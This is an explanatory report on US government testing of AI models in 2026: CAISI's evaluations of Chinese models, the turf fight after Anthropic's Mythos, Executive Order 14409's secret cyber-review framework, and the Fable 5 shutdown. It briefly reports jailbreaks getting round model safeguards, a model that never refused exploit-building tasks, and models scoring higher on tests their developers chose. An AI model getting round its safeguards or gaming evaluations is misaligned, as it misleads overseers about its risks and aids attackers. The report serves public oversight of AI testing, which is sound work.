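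Other objections are weaker. Hartford wrongly wrote that CAISI had compared DeepSeek with no other open models; one of the four American models was gpt-oss, which is open. However, NIST's summary gives no separate security scores for gpt-oss, so readers cannot tell from it how much of DeepSeek's weakness is common to open-weight models. Hartford also accused NIST of blurring the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and a downloaded copy, which does not have to send data anywhere. Hartford is right that CAISI reported no spyware or backdoors, but CAISI tested downloaded copies, so its findings on hijacking and jailbreaks apply to people who run the model on their own machines.

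CAISI is not known to have replied to any of these critics directly. The closest it came was a note in the V4 Pro report, where NIST states that CAISI "pre-committed to its overall benchmark suite" and did not choose tests by their results. If accurate, that answers the accusation of cherry-picking, but not the questions about weights or private tests. CAISI also promised fuller descriptions of PortBench and of its statistical method, and it published part of the description of the method in July with the GLM-5.2 assessment.

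### The delayed results on DeepSeek-R1

Finished results had stayed inside the government before the June directive. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy in a State Department technology office, saw the unit evaluate DeepSeek-R1 within a week of the model's release in January 2025. According to his August 2026 Just Security article, *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, the results then went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive.

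CAISI's first public results on R1 came out on 30 September, about eight months after the model's release. The report also covered newer models such as V3.1 and GPT-5, so it must have included testing done after January. It is not known what the January tests found, or whether they covered hijacking and jailbreaks. By NIST's count, downloads of DeepSeek's models had meanwhile grown by nearly 1,000%, which means many people chose to use them without any published government test to consult.

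Remler is only one source, and he wants much faster publication. In *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he proposes that the Commerce Department publish risk assessments of Chinese models within 72 hours of the models' release. But he gave his account under his own name and from first-hand knowledge, and the public has no such account of the June directive. He also wrote in June that all three CAISI reports on Chinese models had come out weeks or months after the technical work was complete. This fits V4 Pro less well, because CAISI tested it in April and reported on it by 1 May. The report on Kimi K2 Thinking came out five weeks after the model's release.

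Remler does not mention any order to withhold the R1 results, or any security reason for doing so.

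## Why were White House and Commerce officials competing over AI testing?

Trump administration officials began to compete seriously over AI testing after Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Because of Mythos, many of them now saw testing as a matter of national security, and no statute assigned it to any agency. CAISI and its predecessor had tested unreleased models since 2024, but the executive order on AI security that President Trump signed eight weeks after the announcement did not mention CAISI.

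### What could Mythos do?

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that in a few weeks Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. Mythos also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, so that someone with an ordinary user's access could take complete control of a machine. It found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

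Software companies can use such findings to fix their products, but attackers can also use them to break in, so Anthropic decided against a general release. It gave Mythos to eleven partner organisations, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It wanted better safeguards before offering such a model widely, and planned to test them first on a less dangerous one.

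On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. They wanted the banks to take precautions against Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, confirmed the meeting on Fox News. Bessent went on to lead the administration's response to Mythos, largely because of the threat to the global financial system, according to Fortune (2026).

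The worry soon went beyond Anthropic. According to Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026), tests by OpenAI and UK AISI showed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable. By early May the White House was considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) contrasts this with the administration's first year, when Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future.

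### Why did Collin Burns leave after four days?

CAISI changed leaders during this competition. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead the center. Burns, a researcher, had worked at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic. Burns was reportedly out after four days.

The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the two sides were fighting in court at the time. Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's technology, and agencies began testing Mythos, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

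Accounts of what happened to Burns differ. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the Washington Post reported that he was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. In Commerce's gentler account, reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the department picked someone else while Burns was still going through onboarding. A Commerce official thanked him for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

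The accounts are closer than they look, because a new director could easily still be in onboarding after four days. They differ mainly on who made the decision and why. Commerce gave no reason for changing its mind. The Post gave one, though it is odd that the White House would learn so late about a job Burns listed on LinkedIn. If the Post is right, the White House had overruled Commerce on who should run CAISI about two months before officials told the unit to stop publishing.

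The new choice was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He had since spent nearly four years at MITRE, a technology research nonprofit, and had earlier worked at the Office of Naval Research and in the White House science office. He had no reported ties to Anthropic.

### The announcement that disappeared

On 5 May, less than two weeks after the news of Fall's selection, CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The New York Times had reported the day before that the White House was considering its own vetting system.

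The announcement gave CAISI a central role in work that the security agencies might have wanted for themselves. The agreements allowed testing in classified environments, according to NIST. Evaluators from other agencies could take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

CAISI took the page down on Friday 8 May, after three days. By the following Monday the link led to an error message, and later to CAISI's general website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). CAISI staff were told to remove the page but not why, according to a source in Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). The White House and Commerce would not say on the record why the page was removed or whether the programme was continuing.

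*The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) reports that The Washington Post attributed the removal to "sensitivity" from the White House. Cairncross's office, ONCD, had an obvious reason to object because it was then promoting a plan to put AI testing elsewhere.

The removal had no obvious security reason, since the page contained no test results and news outlets had already reported the agreements. The agreements seem to have remained in effect, since lawyers advising AI companies still treated them as current in June. The removal makes the June directive less surprising, because the White House had apparently already got CAISI to withdraw something it had published.

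### Who wanted to run the tests?

One person called the dispute between Commerce and national security aides a "knife fight", according to *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, a Washington Post report by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku.

Commerce officials wanted to keep testing at CAISI. They argued that it had already built a robust evaluation system and hired AI experts with advanced degrees, according to MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026), which quotes the Post. CAISI also had working relationships with the companies, which mattered because nobody could force them to hand over a model. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* adds that Commerce officials feared companies would stop cooperating if spy agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see the testing as a weapon.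 The argument is plausible, but the article is not very reliable on this dispute, because it says the draft executive order gave CAISI a formal mandate that does not appear in the leaked text.

ONCD proposed a large new centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US spy agencies. Those agencies know a great deal about hacking, including classified methods and threats. Kahn points out that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to classified information, or the advanced cyber skills found elsewhere in the government. This was a weakness when the most urgent question was how a model could help a hacker.

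But cooperation could partly fix this weakness. NSA specialists had helped with the cyber tests of OpenAI's o1 in 2024, and the May agreements provided for classified work. The intelligence agencies also had gaps. Uren notes that AI companies worry about biological and chemical weapons too, which are not the NSA's speciality. He wanted the intelligence agencies to take part in testing without being in charge of it, which seems the more sensible arrangement.

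The choice also affected how much the public would learn. CAISI had published some of its results, and an intelligence centre would probably have published fewer. Gizmodo later described the fight as partly about how much of the work the public would see.

ONCD was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI models before federal, state or local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*. The plan was fairly far along, and one source said that work on it had begun before Mythos. It was narrower than the proposed intelligence centre because it covered only models that governments used. The Pentagon would also have been testing the products of a company it was fighting in court.

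An unnamed Commerce official later claimed that Lutnick had invited Cairncross in April to help manage CAISI, which is hard to reconcile with Cairncross's promotion of a rival to it. Lutnick may have hoped that sharing control would protect CAISI, or his staff may have opposed a White House role that Lutnick had accepted. The official may also have overstated how much control Lutnick had offered.

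Cairncross had a separate dispute with Bessent. He thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his White House allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Axios reported on 18 June that the clash had "deepened" after a newer dispute over Anthropic, so it had presumably begun earlier. A White House spokeswoman said the two men were working closely together.

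Bessent had influence because banks and operators of critical infrastructure trusted him, and because Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, took his concerns about Mythos seriously. He did not oversee any AI testing and is not known to have backed a particular agency to run it. Lutnick was apparently in a weaker position. According to Axios' sources, he had at one point been out of favour, partly because he lacked a firm grasp of his own department's responsibilities.

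### Voluntary or mandatory?

Officials also disagreed about whether testing should be mandatory. Some people in the intelligence community and elsewhere thought it needed to be, one source told the Post. Others in the administration wanted as little new oversight as possible.

Hassett made this disagreement public in early May, when he suggested that new models might go through a process like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs. A drug company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the agency approves it, so his suggestion sounded like a licensing system. Within hours, Wiles answered on X that "picking winners and losers" was not the president's business. Hassett later told CNBC that nobody wanted a giant new bureaucracy to approve AI models.

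David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI and crypto adviser until late March, was the best-known opponent of regulation. He still advised the president from outside the White House. In May he argued on Fox Business that American labs were not the real issue, because Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months. He wanted the government to strengthen its computer systems before then. This is a good reason to improve defences, but it does little to justify opposing testing, which could help defenders learn what to prepare for.

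### What was in the draft order?

Officials from several agencies spent weeks negotiating an executive order, and Trump planned to sign it on Thursday 21 May. The draft leaked, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* includes the full text.

The draft gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director would decide when a model was capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The director first had to consult the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Cairncross, but not NIST. The three agencies had to consult NIST's director only while designing the process. The draft did not mention CAISI.

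Commerce had therefore lost most of the argument over cyber testing. Cairncross had won only part of it. The draft gave him a formal say in the NSA's decisions, and other agencies would consult the chief of staff through him, but it did not create a centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Bessent gained a lot, since the Treasury would lead a new clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would work with the government to find and fix software flaws.

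The Treasury's involvement puzzled some people in the industry, because CISA and NIST usually led such work. A tech industry source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) could not see what expertise the Treasury had.

The draft would also have let developers give the government early access to their most capable models. Many reports described this as a 90-day review before public release, but the draft made participation voluntary and set 90 days as the maximum. The period ended when the developer released the model to "other trusted partners", who might have it for some time before the public did, so public release could come more than 90 days after the government got access.

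OpenAI had followed GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 in about two months, so a company that used the full ninety days might have had a newer model ready before it could release the old one. The government had its own reason for wanting more time. A former federal official told CyberScoop (*Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*) that earlier testing had involved "a lot of hand holding" from the companies, which explained what they expected their models to do. Agencies now felt ready to examine models themselves.

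### Why did Trump postpone it?

Trump called off the signing hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He said the order "could have been a blocker", according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026).

Some of Nextgov's sources said the ceremony was postponed simply because several chief executives could not attend. Their absence may have made postponing easier, but it does not explain why Trump criticised the order itself or why its terms later changed.

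By most accounts, Sacks played a large part in the decision. He attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose voluntary testing. He then told Trump that the testing would work as a licensing system in practice and slow new releases, according to a Politico story that Kahn relays. He also feared that a future administration could make testing compulsory. The draft order stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing, but a later president could still have issued a different order.

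Axios reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk denied influencing the decision and wrote on X that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. According to Semafor, officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office supported the industry's objections.

The industry was divided, though. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated they favoured the voluntary system. Another concern was that giving the US government a model for up to 90 days might stop companies from sharing it with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests.

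### How did 90 days become 30?

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross then worked together to revive the order, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Bessent and Cairncross both wanted it signed, whatever they thought of each other. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that it could not put off a decision forever because their models would keep getting more powerful.

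Officials worked through the weekend and met at the White House on Monday 1 June, with Sacks joining by phone. Trump approved the order that night, once he felt enough of the industry would accept a 30-day period. Aides finished the text on Tuesday morning and he signed it the same day.

A source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credited Sacks with getting the shorter period and keeping the framework voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory. The source also said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, the National Economic Council's deputy director, had pushed for the language against mandatory licensing. The leaked draft was already voluntary and contained the licensing clause word for word, so Sacks did not win all of this after 21 May. WIRED found few substantive changes besides the shorter period.

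The late negotiations therefore did little to restore CAISI's position. The officials who complained to the Wall Street Journal about duplicated work were partly right, because CAISI had done cyber testing since its first published evaluation. But the new process would also use secret information that CAISI's staff might not have.

Cairncross's office had spent the spring trying to put AI testing elsewhere. Rivalry may therefore have contributed to the June directive, along with the security fears the Journal's sources described, though no official has said that rivalry was a factor.

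## What testing system did the executive order set up?

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. By the same deadline, they also had to set up a voluntary framework through which developers could show the government their strongest models before release. The order does not make the framework secret, but the White House has kept it from the public.

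### Who designs the tests, and who decides?

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work, as in the leaked draft. They must consult NIST's director, so NIST can comment on the design but does not lead it.

The tests are meant to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The final text in the Federal Register, like the draft, leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who does not have to consult Commerce or NIST.

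Read strictly, the phrase refers to where the threshold lies, and the order does not specify who decides whether a particular model has reached it. In a note for AI developers and investors, lawyers at Ropes & Gray interpreted the order as giving the NSA's director the final decision. They are probably right in practice, because only people who know a classified threshold can apply it.

The firm called putting an intelligence agency in the lead for evaluating commercial AI a significant choice. One effect is that outsiders have no say in the criteria. CAISI asked for public comment on its benchmark guidance in January, but the public is not allowed to see the threshold. Developers may not know in advance whether their models will reach it.

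The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not define "researchers", set a deadline for sharing, or provide for a public version. Classified results can normally go only to people with a security clearance, which most academic AI researchers do not have.

### What does the framework let developers do?

A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before passing the model to "other trusted partners". The leaked draft had allowed 90 days. The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

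The word "other" implies that the government counts as the first trusted partner. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's lawsuit over the framework, calls the government's 30 days "exclusive access". The order does not use that phrase, but the effect is similar if nobody else outside the company has the model yet.

The government's access comes with conditions covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider leaks. These conditions protect the company and limit what officials can later disclose about the model.

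The final order kept the draft's clause against mandatory licensing. The clause applies only to section 3, so it does not restrict the government's powers under other laws. The clause's limited scope became important ten days after Trump signed the order.

The Congressional Research Service pointed out several gaps in the voluntary testing system. Major developers could decline to take part, the agencies could define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. The order also provides no new money. Storing details of the most capable models in federal computer systems would also give hackers a new target.

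### Why only cyber?

The threshold depends only on a model's cyber abilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, even if it could guide a novice through making a dangerous biological virus. The order creates no equivalent process for biological or chemical weapons, or for models that act against their operators' wishes, probably because Mythos had made officials worry mainly about software flaws.

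The limit may be looser in practice, because the order doesn't prohibit officials from testing a covered model's biology knowledge during the 30 days. But it doesn't require these tests, and none of the three lead agencies specialises in biology. Testing biology knowledge remained part of CAISI's job under its agreements with companies.

The order is also about what models can do and does not mention testing their safeguards, though CAISI had tested both. Safeguards matter because a very capable model with strong ones may be less dangerous to release than a weaker model that anyone can jailbreak.

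The same week, on 5 June, Trump also issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 to speed up the use of AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. It also directs the defense and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to help companies secure data centres and advanced AI technology. This help could include joint testing, and the NSA is to provide its share through its AI Security Center. The research service's summary does not mention a role for the Commerce Department.

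The two documents give the NSA several roles. It helps design the cyber tests, its director has the main say on which models are covered, and the memorandum makes it one of the agencies that should use such models. The NSA breaks into foreign networks, so it has an obvious use for a model that finds unknown flaws. Neither document explains what happens if using flaws for this purpose conflicts with warning the public about them.

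### What would happen to one model?

Suppose an American company finishes training Heron, an imaginary closed model, and the company's own tests suggest that Heron is extremely good at finding software flaws. A few of the details below come from press accounts of the framework.

On 1 March the company asks the government whether Heron is covered. The NSA runs its classified tests, and the company learns the answer, but it may not learn Heron's score or how close the model came to the threshold. If Heron is not covered, the company can release it whenever it likes, and the public may never know about the request.

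If Heron is covered, the company gives officials access on 10 March. Over the next 30 days, the officials learn what the model can do in attack and defence. They may find flaws in widely used software, which they can pass to the Treasury's new clearinghouse so that the software's makers can fix them. Meanwhile, the company and Cairncross's office agree on which customers should get Heron next.

On 9 April a large bank and a power company receive Heron. They can see for themselves how capable it is, but they may not get the NSA's results. A small hospital that runs the same vulnerable software may hear nothing until Heron's developer announces the model in May.

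The public then sees whatever the company decides to publish. The order does not require anyone to reveal that the government tested Heron, that Heron passed the threshold, or that officials asked for changes. The company could also have skipped the process.

Under its earlier process, CAISI could have tested Heron's biology knowledge and safeguards as well as its hacking ability, and told the company the results before launch. If CAISI had followed the institute's 2024 practice, it would also have published the methods and scores. Some of the 2024 tests used public challenges, so outside researchers could have tried the same tasks on other models.

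| | CAISI's agreements | The order's process |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | CAISI, with help from other agencies | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Subjects | Cyber, biology, chemistry, safeguards | Cyber |
| Access | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners |
| Open-weight models | Tested after release | Reportedly exempt |
| What the developer learns | Findings, before launch in the 2024 tests | Assessments "as appropriate" |
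| What the public learns | Two reports in 2024, none on an American model since | No provision for publication |

The public loses less in practice than a comparison with 2024 suggests, because Heron might well have gone without a public report on either route. But CAISI's results were mostly unclassified, and a change of policy would have been enough to release them. Under the order, somebody would first have to declassify them.

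### The demand that shut down Anthropic's newest models

The administration soon acted against a released model without using the new process. By June Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public relative of Mythos, and also had a more advanced model, Mythos 5. On 12 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to a PBS NewsHour segment by Sy and Hudgins. Officials feared people could use the method to get help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

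Trump agreed there was a problem, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted foreign access to both models. Protect Democracy says the bureau gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off every user, presumably because it could not separate foreign users from American ones that quickly.

The government and Amazon had released few details about what the researchers found. Anthropic argued that other models, some of them open-source, could do the same things. Amrith Ramkumar, the Wall Street Journal reporter who had broken the CAISI story three days before the shutdown, told PBS that many security experts who had seen the findings thought the government had overreacted. Dozens of researchers and technology workers signed an open letter complaining that the action had taken the best models away from defenders.

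The main factual dispute was whether Fable 5 was any worse than its competitors. CAISI had answered that kind of question in its reports on DeepSeek by running the same jailbreaks on several models. No comparable government report on Fable 5 was public, so people who had not seen the findings could not tell who was right. The lack of a public report was more damaging because the Pentagon's long quarrel with Anthropic gave people a reason to suspect that the decision was not only about security.

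The shutdown lasted 18 days for most users. Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 to a small group of "trusted partners" that government agencies had designated, and on 30 June the bureau lifted all its controls on both models. The government did not name the partners or publish the criteria for choosing them.

The order's clause against mandatory licensing did not stop Commerce, because it relied on export-control powers. The government had never used those powers to control access to an AI model. The episode probably also changed how companies understood the word "voluntary", since a developer deciding whether to join the framework now knew that the government could make it withdraw a product in an afternoon.

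OpenAI soon agreed to limit its next models to partners the government had vetted. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) describes this as a response to a government request. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) instead reports that the White House "told" OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. So soon after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI may not have seen much difference between a request and an order.

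### The clearinghouse

The order's clearinghouse for software flaws was due by 2 July, and the White House announced it on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE. The White House said the clearinghouse was already taking in reports of flaws and ranking them by urgency. It did not identify the participating companies, the terms they had agreed to, or the programme's legal authority.

The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from some legal risks when they share information about cyber threats. Those protections were due to expire on 30 September, and a senior official admitted that the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" without them. In early September Congress was considering an extension of the protections by just over two months.

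### The framework of August 2026

On Monday 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework was finished, but would not reveal its contents. According to an Axios report that Protect Democracy quotes, the official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds behind the framework are classified, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

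Officials went through the framework with staff from leading companies at the White House the next day. According to Semafor, the officials told the companies they would not release the framework, though they planned a public event to promote it later that month. Some people in the industry worried that companies outside the meeting would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

The known details of the framework come from people who attended or heard about these meetings. According to Axios, it defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". This sounds broader than the order, which mentions only cyber abilities. However, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes the framework as one for vetting cybersecurity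 risks. The article's sources may have been summarising the framework's purpose, or the broader wording may have little effect in practice.

Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the 30-day review. During that time, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log all access to it, and limit which of its own employees could use it. These rules guard against theft and leaks, which are dangers with a model that can break into computers. The limit on employees might also exclude some who would normally be improving the model's safeguards.

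Open-weight models are exempt. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that such models did not yet match the best closed American ones, so the exemption may have excluded few dangerous models at the time. The exemption is still odd, because testing before release is more valuable for open models, which nobody can recall afterward. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the system to these models. Even then, Chinese developers would be unlikely to give the NSA their open-weight models a month before release, so testing those models after release, as CAISI did, would still be necessary.

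The White House has not published a list of participants. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI attended the August meeting, but their attendance does not show that they submitted models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports, citing Semafor, that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the briefings. A small company with a very capable closed model might therefore have to decide whether to volunteer without knowing the rules its larger competitors had read.

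On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that favours small government, to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but wanted it to publish the standards, structure and requirements. That seems reasonable, since the government could publish the procedure without revealing any model's weaknesses.

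### The lawsuit over the records

Protect Democracy had already tried to get the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. On 7 August it asked Cairncross's office (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security for the framework's text, legal authority and participating companies, and for the same information about GOLD EAGLE. Ten days later, ONCD said it would need more than 20 days because it had too few resources to search for the records.

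The nonprofit sued on 1 September and asked the court to order the records released by the end of the month. Its main argument for speed was that companies release new models every few weeks or months, so an ordinary lawsuit might not end until several models had gone through the review under rules outsiders could not examine.

Some of Protect Democracy's public claims went further than the evidence. Allen (2026) wrote in the group's page on the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, that the executive branch was "now choosing which companies can release their products". The order gives it no such power, though the action against Anthropic shows why someone might describe the system that way.

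By mid-September, the White House science office had handed over the first records, 132 pages that were almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the unsurprising fact that Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October ONCD replied for all four defendants. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and refused to release any of them because it considered every page exempt.

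The refusal still revealed more than the 132 pages, because ONCD included an index describing the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". That is short for rules on who may use the most capable AI models and when, so officials may be settling many details case by case.

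Another 28 records, dated from 25 June to 17 September, are messages to AI companies identifying partners that officials had cleared for early access to a covered model. The government was therefore approving partners more than five weeks before it finished the framework, and was still doing so six weeks afterwards. The messages are the best available evidence that companies are taking part, although the index does not include the companies' names.

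ONCD said it withheld these messages partly because the partners came from confidential customer lists, which it had received for national security purposes. If so, an organisation probably has little chance of early access unless it is already a customer of the AI company. Another part of the order tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, but few of them are likely to be on such a list.

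The remaining record is a draft of the executive order. It is dated 24 May, three days after Trump called off the first signing, and includes discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The government cited this draft as its record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The index lists no final legal opinion and no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

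The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for national security secrets, warning that disclosure could cause "grave damage". That exemption covers only properly classified information. In August a White House official had described the framework as unclassified, and Protect Democracy had told the court that it was not asking for classified material. Officials may have classified the document later, or it may contain classified passages that the official did not account for. Classified passages alone would not justify withholding all seven pages, because agencies must release any part they can reasonably separate from the secret ones. ONCD said it could not separate any part of the framework for release.

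The government also cited the 2015 information-sharing law and the protection for presidents' communications with their advisers, so it could still keep the framework secret if a court rejected its classification argument. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

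## How strong is the national-security case for keeping results secret?

No official has publicly argued that CAISI's reports put the country at risk, so anyone judging the case for secrecy has to construct most of it. The closest thing to an official reason comes from the Wall Street Journal's sources, who, according to Gizmodo, described a worry that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. This explains why officials were nervous about the models, but not how a report about a model would make misuse easier.

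Executive Order 14409 classifies the new process for measuring cyber abilities, according to the text in the Federal Register, but gives no reason. CCStartup's *White House internal fight stalls US AI regulation after Mythos* (2026) reports that national security officials wanted intelligence agencies, rather than civilian standards bodies, to evaluate models with offensive hacking skills. The site is a weak source and names none of these officials. Even if an intelligence agency ran the tests, a civilian agency could publish the scores.

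Most of the arguments below for secrecy are therefore inferences from how AI testing works, supported by what the British government has written about its own tests.

### What could a published report give away?

Criminals can use a published evaluation to find a free model that is good at hacking and willing to help. In July 2026 NIST published CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release. In ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, the model never refused to help.

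The danger is probably greater in biology. A hacker can run malware to see whether it works, but an untrained person who asks a model how to grow a virus can't easily check the answer. A government report that the model's answers were accurate would give that person the missing confirmation.

Adversaries may also learn from published reports what the government knows. If agencies published their tests, a foreign intelligence service could look for the kinds of attack they had left out. Hickok (2026), a critic of the new system, accepts this point in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, writing that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Hickok runs research at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a group concerned with AI and fundamental rights. If the threshold for review were public, a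 developer that wanted to avoid review could also aim just below it.

Developers can also train a model to pass a test they have seen. Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024), which later became UK AISI, said it kept the details of its methods confidential because of the risk of manipulation. DeepSeek V4 Pro did much better on the tests DeepSeek had picked than on CAISI's, which suggests that familiar tests can make a model look much better than it is.

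A tester working with a model like Mythos may find real flaws in software that millions of people use. Publishing the details before the software's maker has a fix would help attackers, and even naming the product might show them where to look. Publishing a new way around a model's safeguards before the developer has a fix would also help attackers.

Secrecy may also help keep companies cooperating. They give CAISI unreleased models voluntarily, sometimes with the safeguards removed. A company that expected an embarrassing report a week before its launch might decline, and the government would then learn nothing. A security official could reasonably give up public reports to keep that access.

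The best argument for the June directive in particular is that three agencies were just starting to design a secret threshold, and officials could not yet tell which of CAISI's results might help outsiders guess it. Because a published report cannot be taken back, this would justify a pause of a few weeks, perhaps until the August deadline for the new system. The argument gets weaker with every month after that, and it never applied well to results about a model's views on Taiwan.

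### What is the case for publishing?

Hickok's main complaint is the lack of accountability. When the government assesses drugs, cars or building projects, it usually publishes its criteria and keeps records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether officials apply the threshold consistently. Hickok saw the June directive as a sign that this secrecy was spreading to a civilian agency whose work had been public.

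The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a drug regulator can keep a product off the market, so the manufacturer needs to know the rules, while CAISI has no such power. A list of a model's weaknesses is also more useful to a criminal than a list of a drug's side effects. But the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June showed that the government can stop a product without a formal approval system. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Fable 5 only days before the model went offline. If so, the government probably had unpublished evidence that could have helped settle the argument over Fable's safeguards.

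Publication also helps people find mistakes. Critics could object to CAISI's private benchmarks and its choice of comparison models because CAISI had described them. A month before the halt, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI, Axios reported. Scientists can measure rigorously in private, but other people then can't check their results.

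Buyers have few other sources of model evaluations. Remler's Just Security article notes that Microsoft is the only major cloud provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now warns in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves the assessment to the customer. A hospital or small software firm is unlikely to build its own hijacking test.

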